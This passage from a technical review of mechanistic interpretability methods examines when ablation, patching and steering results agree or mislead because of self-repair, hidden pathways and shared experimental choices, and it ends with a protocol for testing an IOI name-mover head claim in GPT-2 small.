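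$$\frac{0.2\times0.8^3}{0.2\times0.8^3+0.8\times0.2^3}=0.94 .$$

Multiplying in this way is valid only if the methods' errors are independent given whether the claim is true. Among false claims, for example, patching must be no more likely to give a false positive when ablation has given one.

Now suppose that half of each method's false positives come from one cause that misleads all three methods at once, on 10% of false claims. To keep its false-positive rate at 20%, each method must also err independently on one-ninth of the other 90%. The chance that all three support a false claim is then $0.1+0.9\times(1/9)^3=0.101$ instead of 0.008, and three agreements raise the probability that a claim is true only to 0.56.

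| Share of false positives with a common cause | One positive | Two positives | Three positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Every method has the same 20% error rate in every row, so testing the methods one at a time wouldn't reveal which row applies. In the last row, agreement from the third method slightly lowers the probability, because all three methods are always positive when the common cause acts, but each has a 20% chance of missing a true claim. More methods of the same kind wouldn't help much. They would all be positive on at least 10% of false claims, so the probability could never exceed 0.71.

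### Errors in the same and in opposite directions

The main problems bias each method's results in a fairly predictable direction. Ablation and noising are in the same column of this table because both remove a component's normal value from a clean run.

| Problem | Ablation and noising | Denoising | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair | Understates a component that has a backup | Measures that component fairly but misses a dormant backup | Probably understates, if later layers oppose the vector |
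| Breakage in an unnatural state | Overstates | Usually understates, because the damaged model recovers less | Understates at high strength, when the text becomes incoherent |
| Hidden pathway | Can overstate | Overstates | Overstates |
| Edit too small to leave a stable region | Understates | Understates | Understates |

Other experimental choices can reverse these tendencies. For example, when the metric is logit difference, damage that lowers the logits of both answers can look like recovery under denoising.

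Several methods can make the same error when they push the model in the same way. Patching between two prompts and steering with the average difference between such prompts move the residual stream in similar directions. If that direction activates a dormant unit, both methods can succeed because of that unit. In Liu and Chen's benchmark, one planted pathway could mislead patching, mean-difference steering and DAS, although ordinary interventions rarely showed signs of relying on such pathways in unmodified models.

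Negative results can also agree. Gong and colleagues tried four replacement values for single-head ablations, which identify the IOI backup heads poorly. The AUROC was 0.60 with zero ablation, 0.75 with mean, 0.69 with resample and 0.70 with Gaussian replacement. Their own ranking, which accounts for the removal of the name mover heads, scored between 0.94 and 0.97 with all four. Changing the replacement value therefore did little to correct an error that came from ablating one head at a time.

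*Refit the Probe* (2026) describes a similar blind spot for directions. Removing the single direction that a probe had read from a pretrained Mamba model lowered accuracy on a parity task by 0.02%, but erasing the whole relevant subspace removed almost all of the model's accuracy. In the invented example, the probability that a claim is true falls from 0.2 to 0.004 after it fails three independent tests. If half of the tests' misses share a cause, the probability falls only to 0.047.

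Self-repair and breakage change an ablation result in opposite directions, but they cancel only by chance. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, a backup restores 0.7 after the ablation, and breakage lowers the logit by another 0.7. The logit falls by exactly 1. For a second head with the same contribution and backup, but with breakage of only 0.1, the logit falls by 0.4. A researcher who sees only the total can't tell which case applies.

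When ablation understates a feature's effect and steering overstates it, averaging the two results doesn't give the feature's normal contribution. *Many Are My Names* (2026) studies features with steering instead of ablation because ablation understates a feature's role when the model can recover the same information from another token. The paper acknowledges that steering is off-distribution, so it interprets only the direction and consistency of the effects. This is a reasonable way to find out what a feature can do.

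The methods can also disagree when neither result is wrong. In the idealised model of *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, this can happen without self-repair. Suppose the decision score is the sum of two components' outputs, and a positive score means "yes". Each component outputs 2 on prompt A and −0.5 on prompt B, so the scores are 4 and −1. Patching either component from A into B raises B's score to 1.5 and flips the answer to "yes". Deleting either component on B gives −0.5, so the answer stays "no". A disagreement like this therefore doesn't show self-repair by itself.

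### Choices that all the methods share

Researchers usually run ablation, patching and steering on the same prompts, with the same metric and reference dataset, so a bad choice of any of these can skew the results of all three.

Suppose the answer to every clean IOI prompt is the second name in the sentence and the answer to every corrupted prompt is the first. A head that carries only the position of the answer will then look like a head that carries the name itself. Patching the head switches the answer, ablating it removes information the model uses, and steering with the average difference between its clean and corrupted outputs pushes the model toward the other name. All three results could be mistaken for evidence that the head carries the name, because the answer's position changes whenever the answer does. A fourth method would probably give the same result on these prompts.

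Methods that share a metric can all miss the same components. Probability, for example, can hide heads that lower the score of an already unlikely answer. Sharing a reference dataset also limits what agreement can show. If researchers compute both the ablation mean and the steering vector from sentences that all need a name, neither method tests what makes the model output a name rather than another kind of word.

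### Localisation and editing

The best-known comparison of two kinds of intervention concerns where language models store facts. Meng and colleagues (2022) used causal tracing to choose which layer ROME should edit, and the success of the edits seemed to confirm that the layer stored the fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) then compared tracing and editing on each of 652 facts that GPT-J knew. If both methods identified where a fact was stored, edits should have worked best in the layers where tracing had the strongest effect.

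At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Replacing tracing with an ablation that zeroes activations led to the same conclusion. Hase and colleagues then redesigned the editing task to match causal tracing, with the same noised prompt and the same goal of restoring the right answer, but tracing still explained only about 3% more of the variance.

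One reason is that the edits almost always worked. On average, they achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and more than 96% at every other layer tested except the last. If we treat 99% as the success rate at layers that store the fact and 96% as the rate at layers that don't, a successful edit raises the probability that a layer stores the fact from 0.2 to only 0.205. Because editing works at nearly every layer, its results can agree with any localisation method while providing almost no evidence for it.

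Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store the same fact, so editing one can override what the others contribute. Makelov and colleagues later proposed, more specifically, that such edits can work through dormant directions in the MLP. Either way, Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions, which doesn't make the tracing results wrong.

Agreement between causal tracing and editing also varies between models. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* compared tracing scores with editing success across layers in two models that fill in masked words. The correlation was 0.98 in LLaDA but only 0.33 in Dream, where edits worked in a much wider range of layers than tracing identified.

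### Ablation and patching on the same components

Sometimes two methods agree because they make nearly the same edit. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) compared zero and mean ablation of the units most involved in grammatical tasks. In five models, the performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The average activations in those models were about 0.0001 or less, so mean ablation was almost the same as zero ablation. In GPT-2, where many averages differ considerably from zero, the correlation was 0.54. We can therefore learn little from the high correlations about whether either replacement is misleading.

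Agreement between a method and its approximation is also limited evidence that the method is sound. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared full activation patching with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the same effects. Across the heads of Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation was 0.983, and the two methods' top 20 heads overlapped by 95%. This supports using attribution patching to select heads, but any mistake in what patching measures will appear in both. Two approximations to patching can also disagree with each other. The scores from the two ranking methods that Li and Subramani tested had an average rank correlation of only 0.36 on the same example.

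Two methods can also produce similar totals while ranking different components highly. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) tested 1,024 heads on nine tasks with both mean ablation and patching. For each task, it counted how many of ten heads selected by a third method were among the 100 with the largest effects under each method. In one model, the totals were 31 of 90 for ablation and 32 of 90 for patching. Chance would give about 9, so both methods support the selection to some extent, but the totals don't show whether the same heads were in the top 100 for both.

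Ablation and patching can give very different results for the same component. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026) reports an example in TabPFN, a transformer that makes predictions from tables. For two of the head positions, the effects of ablation and patching both peaked in layers 12 to 13. For a third, ablation had its largest effect in layer 0 and patching in layer 6.

*Beyond Importance* (Guo, Du and Chen, 2026) compared zeroing activations with replacing them with activations from similar prompts, using factual recall in GPT-2 small. The first MLP ranked first among the 24 attention and MLP layers by replacement but ninth by zero ablation. Guo, Du and Chen conclude that this layer supplies information about the kind of fact requested, so the wrong information does more harm than none. The metric may explain part of the disagreement, because in an appendix zero and mean ablation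 also rank this layer first when scored by the squared change used for replacement.

Other conflicts fit the pattern expected when components work only together. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) studied features that become more active as researchers steer a model more strongly and seem to help it notice the steering. Ablating these features gradually reduced how often the model detected steering. Copying all their activations into unsteered runs raised detection only to about 10.5%, so the features contribute to detection but aren't enough to produce it.

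Quirke tested whether ablation and patching results support the stronger claim that a head carries a particular computation. He ablated selected heads in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, then restored their normal activations in the same prompt. In eight cases, this repaired at least 70% of the damage at the prompt's tokens. But this isn't independent confirmation, because restoring everything the ablation changed would remove the damage whatever the head did. Partial restoration mainly shows at which tokens the head matters.

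He then moved the activations to prompts that required a different computation, and none of the eight cases showed clean transfer. For time arithmetic in Qwen, patching from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.209. Patching from a control prompt that required the same computation as the target raised it by 1.338, so the effect was not specific to addition. These negative results are inconclusive because the transfer test had limited sensitivity. In Qwen, even a known Function Vector failed to override an explicit instruction, although it worked when the prompt left the task open.

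### Steering compared with natural values

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) provides the most direct comparison involving steering. It studies a sparse autoencoder feature in Gemma 2 2B that is more active for entities, such as people and films, that the model doesn't know. Steering along this feature raised the rate at which the model declined to answer questions about unknown entities from 33% to 79%. Setting the feature at the entity's last token to a high value from its natural range raised the rate by only 1.5 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. The two interventions also covered different tokens, but setting the feature at that one token to the extreme value reached by steering raised the rate by 12 points.

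They then compared three tests at natural values. *Installation* copies a feature's value from a prompt that shows the behaviour into a matched prompt that doesn't, and *removal* does the reverse. Both are scored as a fraction of the normal difference between the prompts. *Rescue* makes an earlier edit that changes the behaviour, then restores the feature and measures how much of the change this reverses.

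| Feature | Model | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.12 | 0.07 | Not tested |
| Known-entity feature | Gemma 2 2B | 0.05 | 0.20 | Not tested |
| Direction separating known from unknown entities | Gemma 2 2B | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
| Direction separating known from unknown entities | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 features for subject-verb agreement | Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

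Installing the direction in Llama can almost reproduce the behaviour, but removing it has little effect. In Gemma, removing the corresponding direction has more effect than installing it. Che and Li suggest that compensation by later layers may have reduced Llama's removal score and both models' rescue scores. Redundant information elsewhere in Llama would also produce a low removal score, even if no component changed its response. Neither possibility would justify the usual inference from steering, because the unknown-entity feature steers the model strongly but has little effect when installed at natural values.

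### Agreement that still counts

Agreement between two tests is most useful when the likely cause of a false positive in one would make the other come out negative. In the invented example, suppose breakage causes half of ablation's false positives and always makes denoising come out negative. Breakage then can't produce a false positive in both tests, and the chance that both give one falls from 0.04 under independence to 0.022. Two positives raise the probability to 0.88, compared with 0.80 for independent methods and 0.59 for methods that share half of their false positives. Opposite errors can therefore strengthen a yes-or-no conclusion, even though they don't make an average of the two effects accurate.

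Agreement across replacement values can also help rule out side effects of the replacement, if the values differ enough. Zero ablation may do damage by removing a needed constant, which resampling keeps. Resampling may do damage by inserting a wrong answer, which zero ablation doesn't do. If both have a large effect, neither explanation alone accounts for both results. A small effect under both is weaker evidence that a component is unimportant, because the same backup can compensate for its loss in both cases.

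The agreement features in Pythia-70M are the best case among these comparisons, because installation, removal and rescue all had large effects at natural values. But all three tests used the same method to write the features into the residual stream. When Che and Li used another method that matched the requested feature values more closely, installation fell from 0.95 to 0.80 and rescue from 0.88 to 0.56, while removal stayed near 1.

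## Which checks separate the model's mechanism from the effects of the intervention?

Most checks address either off-distribution activations or self-repair, but not both. Freezing parts of the network or ablating several components together can reveal self-repair, but both methods create combinations of activations that may not occur on any text. Training an intervention to stay near natural activations reduces that risk but doesn't address self-repair.

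### Freezing later components and patching one route

A researcher can check whether the final normalisation has hidden part of an ablation's effect by reusing the scale from the normal run in the ablated run. The researcher can also freeze later heads and MLP layers at their normal outputs.

Freezing all later components at once adds little, because an ablation at the last token then changes the logit by exactly the ablated component's direct effect, which the researcher could have calculated without running the experiment. Freezing one group at a time is more useful because it shows which later components compensated. But a frozen component's output still reflects a signal that the ablation removed, so the frozen run is unnatural too. Freezing can also hide a real dependence. For example, ablating the S-inhibition heads appears to do almost nothing if the name mover heads are frozen.

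Path patching avoids the last problem by letting the edit reach a chosen receiver. In the version that Wang and colleagues used on the IOI task, the researcher:

1. runs the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt and saves the output of every head;
2. runs the clean prompt again with one head, the sender, set to its corrupted output and all other heads frozen at their clean outputs, while the MLP layers and normalisation recompute;
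3. saves what the receiver gets as input in that run, then inserts it into a final run on the clean prompt.

If the receiver is the final residual stream, the result is the sender's direct effect. If the receiver is a head in a middle layer, later components can respond in the final run, so self-repair can again hide part of the effect.

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend this to hypotheses about any set of routes. They rewrite the network so that each route from input to output has its own copy of the input. Routes that are important under the hypothesis receive the original input, and all others receive a different input. If the hypothesis is right, the output shouldn't change.

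Take a network with two layers, $f_0(x)=2x$ and $f_1(a)=a^2$, each of which adds its output to the stream. With a separate copy of the input for each route, the output is

$$f_1\big(f_0(x_3)+x_2\big)+f_0(x_1)+x_0 .$$

When every copy is 1, the output is 9 + 2 + 1 = 12. When every copy is 0, it is 0.

| Route that receives 0 instead of 1 | Output | Change |
|---|---|---|
| First layer straight to the output ($x_1$) | 10 | −2 |
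| First layer through the second layer ($x_3$) | 4 | −8 |
| Both routes from the first layer | 2 | −10 |

Ordinary patching of the first layer would give only the last row. Path patching shows that most of the layer's influence goes through the second layer. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues score a hypothesis by the share of the total change it accounts for. The hypothesis that the route through the second layer doesn't matter leaves 8 of the 12 unexplained and scores 33%.

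The method was applied to induction heads in a small transformer with two attention layers. After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", an induction head predicts "athan". The standard account is that a head in the first layer marks "athan" as coming after "N", and the induction head then finds that mark and copies the token. This account explained only 28.2% of the induction heads' effect on the model's loss. Adding routes through other first-layer heads that attend to their own position raised the figure to 48.6%. Ablating the induction heads would have confirmed that they matter, but it would not have shown how incomplete the standard account was.

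Path patching scores depend on the baseline. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn that if a different input makes the loss very high, even a poor hypothesis can score close to 100%. Path patching also can't detect a dormant backup when the other heads are frozen, and it mixes signals from two prompts inside one component. *The Same But Different* (2024), which uses path patching to compare models trained in different languages, adds that the method alone identifies important heads but doesn't explain what they do.

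### Removing components together

Conditional co-ablation is the method with which Gong and colleagues found the IOI backups. For every component in turn, it compares the effect of ablation before and after the researcher removes a main set $S$, such as the three name mover heads. Let $\delta_u$ be the change in the logits when the researcher removes component $u$ from the intact model, and $\delta_{u\mid S}$ the change when the researcher removes $u$ after $S$ is already gone. The score is

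$$\mathrm{score}(u)=E(\delta_{u\mid S})-E(\delta_u),$$

where $E$ is the variance of the change across tokens, weighted by their probabilities in the normal run and averaged over prompts. A change that moves all logits equally therefore counts as zero.

Suppose head A adds 3 to a logit, and the researcher removes A. For simplicity, the table gives effects in logits rather than variances.

| Head | Effect of removal, A present | Effect of removal, A gone | Growth |
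|---|---|---|---|
| Backup that supplies 2.1 when A is missing | 0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Head that always adds 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Head that cancels 0.6 of A's output | 0.6 | 0 | −0.6 |

The subtraction separates backup heads from heads that already mattered before the removal. This score identified the eight IOI backup heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.758 for ranking heads only by their effect after the removal and 0.815 for the best method that uses only the intact model. The third row also shows a limitation of the score, which would rank copy-suppression heads near the bottom even when they supply much of the compensation.

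Gong and colleagues also checked whether rescaling produced the result. When they froze the normalisation scales at their normal values, the known backups kept about 80% of their growth. The AUROC rose to 0.983 because the other heads' scores fell more.

Next they ran a version of Wang and colleagues' completeness test, comparing how far removing the main heads lowers the logit difference in the full model and in the circuit. The paper's summary says that adding the eight highest-ranked heads to the circuit reduced the gap between the two drops from 0.75 to 0.21, but its results table gives a reduction from 0.47 to 0.24, and a gap of 0.50 after adding random heads. The gap shrinks considerably either way, but a small gap doesn't prove that the method found the right heads. Choosing heads only by their effect after the removal gave a smaller gap, 0.18, although those heads include fewer of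 the known backups.

The method also worked in eight models other than GPT-2, where adding the heads it selected completed circuits for repeated sequences better than adding random heads did. The selected heads also did better than each model's next-best induction heads, a harder control, in five of the eight. Gong and colleagues compared the method's scores with a direct measurement of how much repair each head carries, and the average rank correlation across twelve tests was only 0.12.

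The method needs only two runs per candidate, and scoring all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B took six minutes on one GPU. But the researcher has to supply the main set, and a wrong set will produce a list of heads that compensate for something else. Removing several heads at once also moves the model further from its natural states, so some of the growth could be a reaction to the damage.

### Correcting the gradient approximations

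Patching every component separately can be too expensive. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position to test. *Attribution patching* (AtP) estimates all the effects from two forward runs and one backward run. For a component with activation $n(x)$ on the clean prompt and $n(x')$ on the corrupted one, and a metric $\mathcal L$, the estimate is

$$\hat I(n)=\big(n(x')-n(x)\big)^{\!\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial n},$$

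which is the size of the edit multiplied by how strongly the metric responds to a tiny change. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, found two situations in which this estimate misses important components, and proposed a correction for each. They call the corrected method AtP\*.

The gradient-based estimate can fail when an attention weight is already close to its maximum. Suppose a head's weight on one token is the sigmoid of a score, and the score is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the corrupted one. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, but the linear estimate predicts a fall of only 0.02 because the sigmoid is almost flat at 6. Kramár and colleagues address this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network.

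The other failure comes from compensation. Suppose a component has a direct effect of −2 and later layers restore 1.8, so the true total effect is −0.2. If the gradient overestimates the restoration by 10%, the estimate becomes −2 + 1.98 = −0.02, and the component drops far down the ranking. GradDrop addresses this by repeating the backward run once for each layer, blocking the gradient through that layer. When it blocks the layer that compensates, the estimate returns to −2. The final score averages the absolute values of these estimates, so one large estimate is enough for the researcher to notice the component.

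In Pythia-12B, on a prompt about cities and their countries, using exact attention weights produced most of the improvement for attention components, and GradDrop recovered the neurons that plain AtP had missed most badly. Two of the three worst cases had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, as expected if compensation caused the error. GradDrop helped less when Kramár and colleagues averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tended to be specific to one prompt.

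These corrections make AtP a better approximation of patching, but they don't remove self-repair from patching itself. Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the top-ranked components with real patches. In the example, the real patch would give −0.2, and a researcher relying on it would again think the component unimportant. They acknowledge this problem and expect GradDrop to reduce it only to some degree.

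Researchers can also test whether the ranking missed any components. They patch random subsets of the remaining components, compare the results with and without each component, and calculate an upper limit on that component's effect. The calculation assumes that effects roughly add up, but backup components violate that assumption.

Later methods changed the gradient in other ways:

- EAP-IG, one of the two ranking methods that Li and Subramani tested, averages the gradient at several points between the corrupted and clean inputs, so one flat region matters less.
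- *RelP* (2025) replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, a technique for dividing an output among the parts that produced it.
- *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) freezes the normalisation scale in the backward run and makes the attention weights more even. Attention weights always add up to 1, so when one token loses weight, others gain it. If those tokens carry the same information, the head's output hardly changes, and the gradient shows little effect for any of them.
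- *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction to the linear estimate.

Gong and colleagues' results suggest a limit to all of these when the aim is to find backups. They removed the name mover heads together with eight heads selected by GradDrop, and compared the result with removing the name mover heads and the known backups. The two logit differences were 2.70 apart, compared with 1.24 when the eight heads were random and 0.99 when Gong and colleagues selected them with their own method. GradDrop was designed to approximate patching in the intact model, where a backup may do very little, so this is not evidence that it fails at its original purpose.

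### Training interventions to stay near natural activations

Grant and colleagues use a *counterfactual latent loss* to keep DAS from producing unnatural activations. The method needs a target for each patch. Suppose a patch in the IOI task should change the stored position of the answer from "first" to "second" and leave everything else alone. The researcher collects natural activations from prompts where the answer is second and the other variables have the intended values, and averages them. If $\hat h$ is the patched activation and $h_{CL}$ this average, the loss is

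$$\mathcal L_{CL}=\tfrac12\,\|\hat h-h_{CL}\|_2^2-\tfrac12\,\frac{\hat h\cdot h_{CL}}{\|\hat h\|_2\,\|h_{CL}\|_2}.$$

The first term of $\mathcal L_{CL}$ penalises distance from the target, and the second rewards pointing in the same direction. Training minimises $\epsilon\,\mathcal L_{CL}+\mathcal L_{DAS}$, where $\epsilon$ weights the penalty and $\mathcal L_{DAS}$ is the usual objective of producing the intended answer.

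On the price-tagging task in the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of $\epsilon$ brought the patched activations closer to natural ones without lowering accuracy. Grant and colleagues then restricted the loss to the dimensions that carry the variables and trained DAS on that loss alone, without target answers. On their small synthetic task, this variant reduced the divergence, and its alignments worked better than those of ordinary DAS on classes left out of training.

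The average can be a poor target because it may not be a natural activation. If the natural activations with the right values are (1, 1) and (1, −1), their average is (1, 0). The loss is 0.15 at (1, 1) and −0.5 at (1, 0), so training would push activations toward the average. This matters little when activations with the same values cluster tightly, and more when they lie on a curve, which is why manifold steering follows the curve.

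Grant and colleagues stress that a smaller divergence doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, and Liu and Chen's results with planted pathways support this. A researcher who uses the loss should therefore also check what the later layers do, for example by looking for units that the patch activates but natural inputs never do, or by using Hidden-Pathway Contribution. Grant and colleagues also recommend reporting any remaining divergence that later layers can respond to, and testing the intervention in other contexts.

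### Matched controls and doses

A control measures how much of an effect any intervention of the same size would have produced. The usual control for a steering vector is a random direction of equal length, but this is a lenient test because models respond more strongly to some meaningful directions than to random ones. A direction for an unrelated concept is a harder test, and the past-tense vector of Shih and colleagues failed it in Qwen.

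A control component should match the original in depth and in how much damage its removal does, and more than one control set is needed. When Gong and colleagues froze eight random heads after removing the name mover heads, the logit difference fell by a further 0.27 on average, with an uncertainty of ±0.37. A single random set could have changed the comparison with the 0.90 from the heads they selected.

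Varying the size of the edit can expose a hidden pathway. Suppose the activation changes by 1 along some direction between two natural prompts, and the natural mechanism adds 2 to the logit difference per unit of change. Suppose also that a hidden unit switches on only when the change exceeds 1.2, and then adds 10 per unit of change.

| Size of the edit | Natural mechanism adds | Hidden unit adds |
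|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (natural size) | 2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 18 |

A researcher who tested only an edit of size 3 would attribute four times as much effect to the direction as the natural mechanism produces. Stable regions in the residual stream also produce jumps in the curve, so a jump doesn't prove that there is a hidden unit. Testing whether an edit of natural size has an effect is more useful, but it misses pathways that an unusual combination of ordinary values is enough to activate.

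Repeating the experiment with another replacement value or metric tests whether the result depends on that choice. It helps to decide beforehand how to interpret differing results, because otherwise a researcher can run several versions and report only the one that fits their hypothesis.

### A protocol for one claim

One claim about GPT-2 small is that the tenth head in layer 9 moves the name in the IOI task, meaning that it attends to "Mary" and copies that name into the output. The head might instead raise the scores of all names, carry the position of the answer, or pass information to later heads that do the copying. The numbers below are invented.

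1. **Observe the normal run.** Record where the head attends at the last token and how much it adds to each name's logit. Suppose it attends mostly to "Mary" and adds 1.4 to "Mary" and 0.2 to "John", a direct effect of 1.2 on the logit difference. If it added 1.4 to both, it would be a general booster of names. If it added nothing to either, it could matter only through later components, and the claim would be wrong as stated.

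2. **Ablate the head.** Replace its output with the one from a three-name sentence. Suppose the logit difference falls by 0.3. A fall of 1.2 would suggest little net compensation. Even a fall of zero wouldn't refute the claim, because the head still writes 1.2 in the normal run.

3. **Freeze later parts in stages.** Suppose the fall grows to 0.4 with the normalisation scale frozen, 0.9 with later heads frozen as well, and 1.2 with later MLP layers frozen too. Later heads then hid about 0.5. If one of them went from adding 0 to adding 0.5, it is a backup, and the claim stands. If it went from −0.5 to 0, it normally cancels part of the first head's output. The first head still moves the name, but the normal answer depends on it for less than 1.2.

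4. **Remove heads together.** Ablate all three name mover heads, rank the others by how much their effect grows, and ablate the top ones as well. Compare the damage with that from several matched sets. If the selected heads do much more damage, the claim should become that this head is one of several that can move the name. If they do no more than the matched sets, there is no good evidence of backups.

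5. **Test what the head carries.** Copy its output from "When John and Alice went to the store, John bought flowers for". The logit of "Alice" should rise. A fall in "Mary" alone shows that the head matters, but not that it carries a name. Then copy its output from "When Mary and John went to the store, John bought flowers for", which has the same answer in the other position. If this pushes the model toward "John", the head carries the position and the claim is wrong.

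6. **Trace the head's input.** Use path patching to change only the signal that the S-inhibition heads send to this head. Its attention should shift from "Mary" toward "John". If it doesn't, the head may still copy the name, but the explanation of how it picks the right one has to change.

7. **Vary the edit.** Replace the head's output with blends of its clean and corrupted outputs, and repeat the ablation with the mean over three-name sentences. Record both names' logits as well as their difference. If the effect appears only when the edit goes beyond the corrupted output, it may depend on an unnatural state. If only zero ablation has an effect, the head probably supplies something constant rather than the name.

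8. **Look at ordinary text.** Find passages where the head attends to a name and check whether it raises that name's score. This step needs no corrupted prompts. If the head copies names only in IOI sentences, the claim holds only for those sentences. If it copies many kinds of words, "moves the name" is too narrow a description of what it does.
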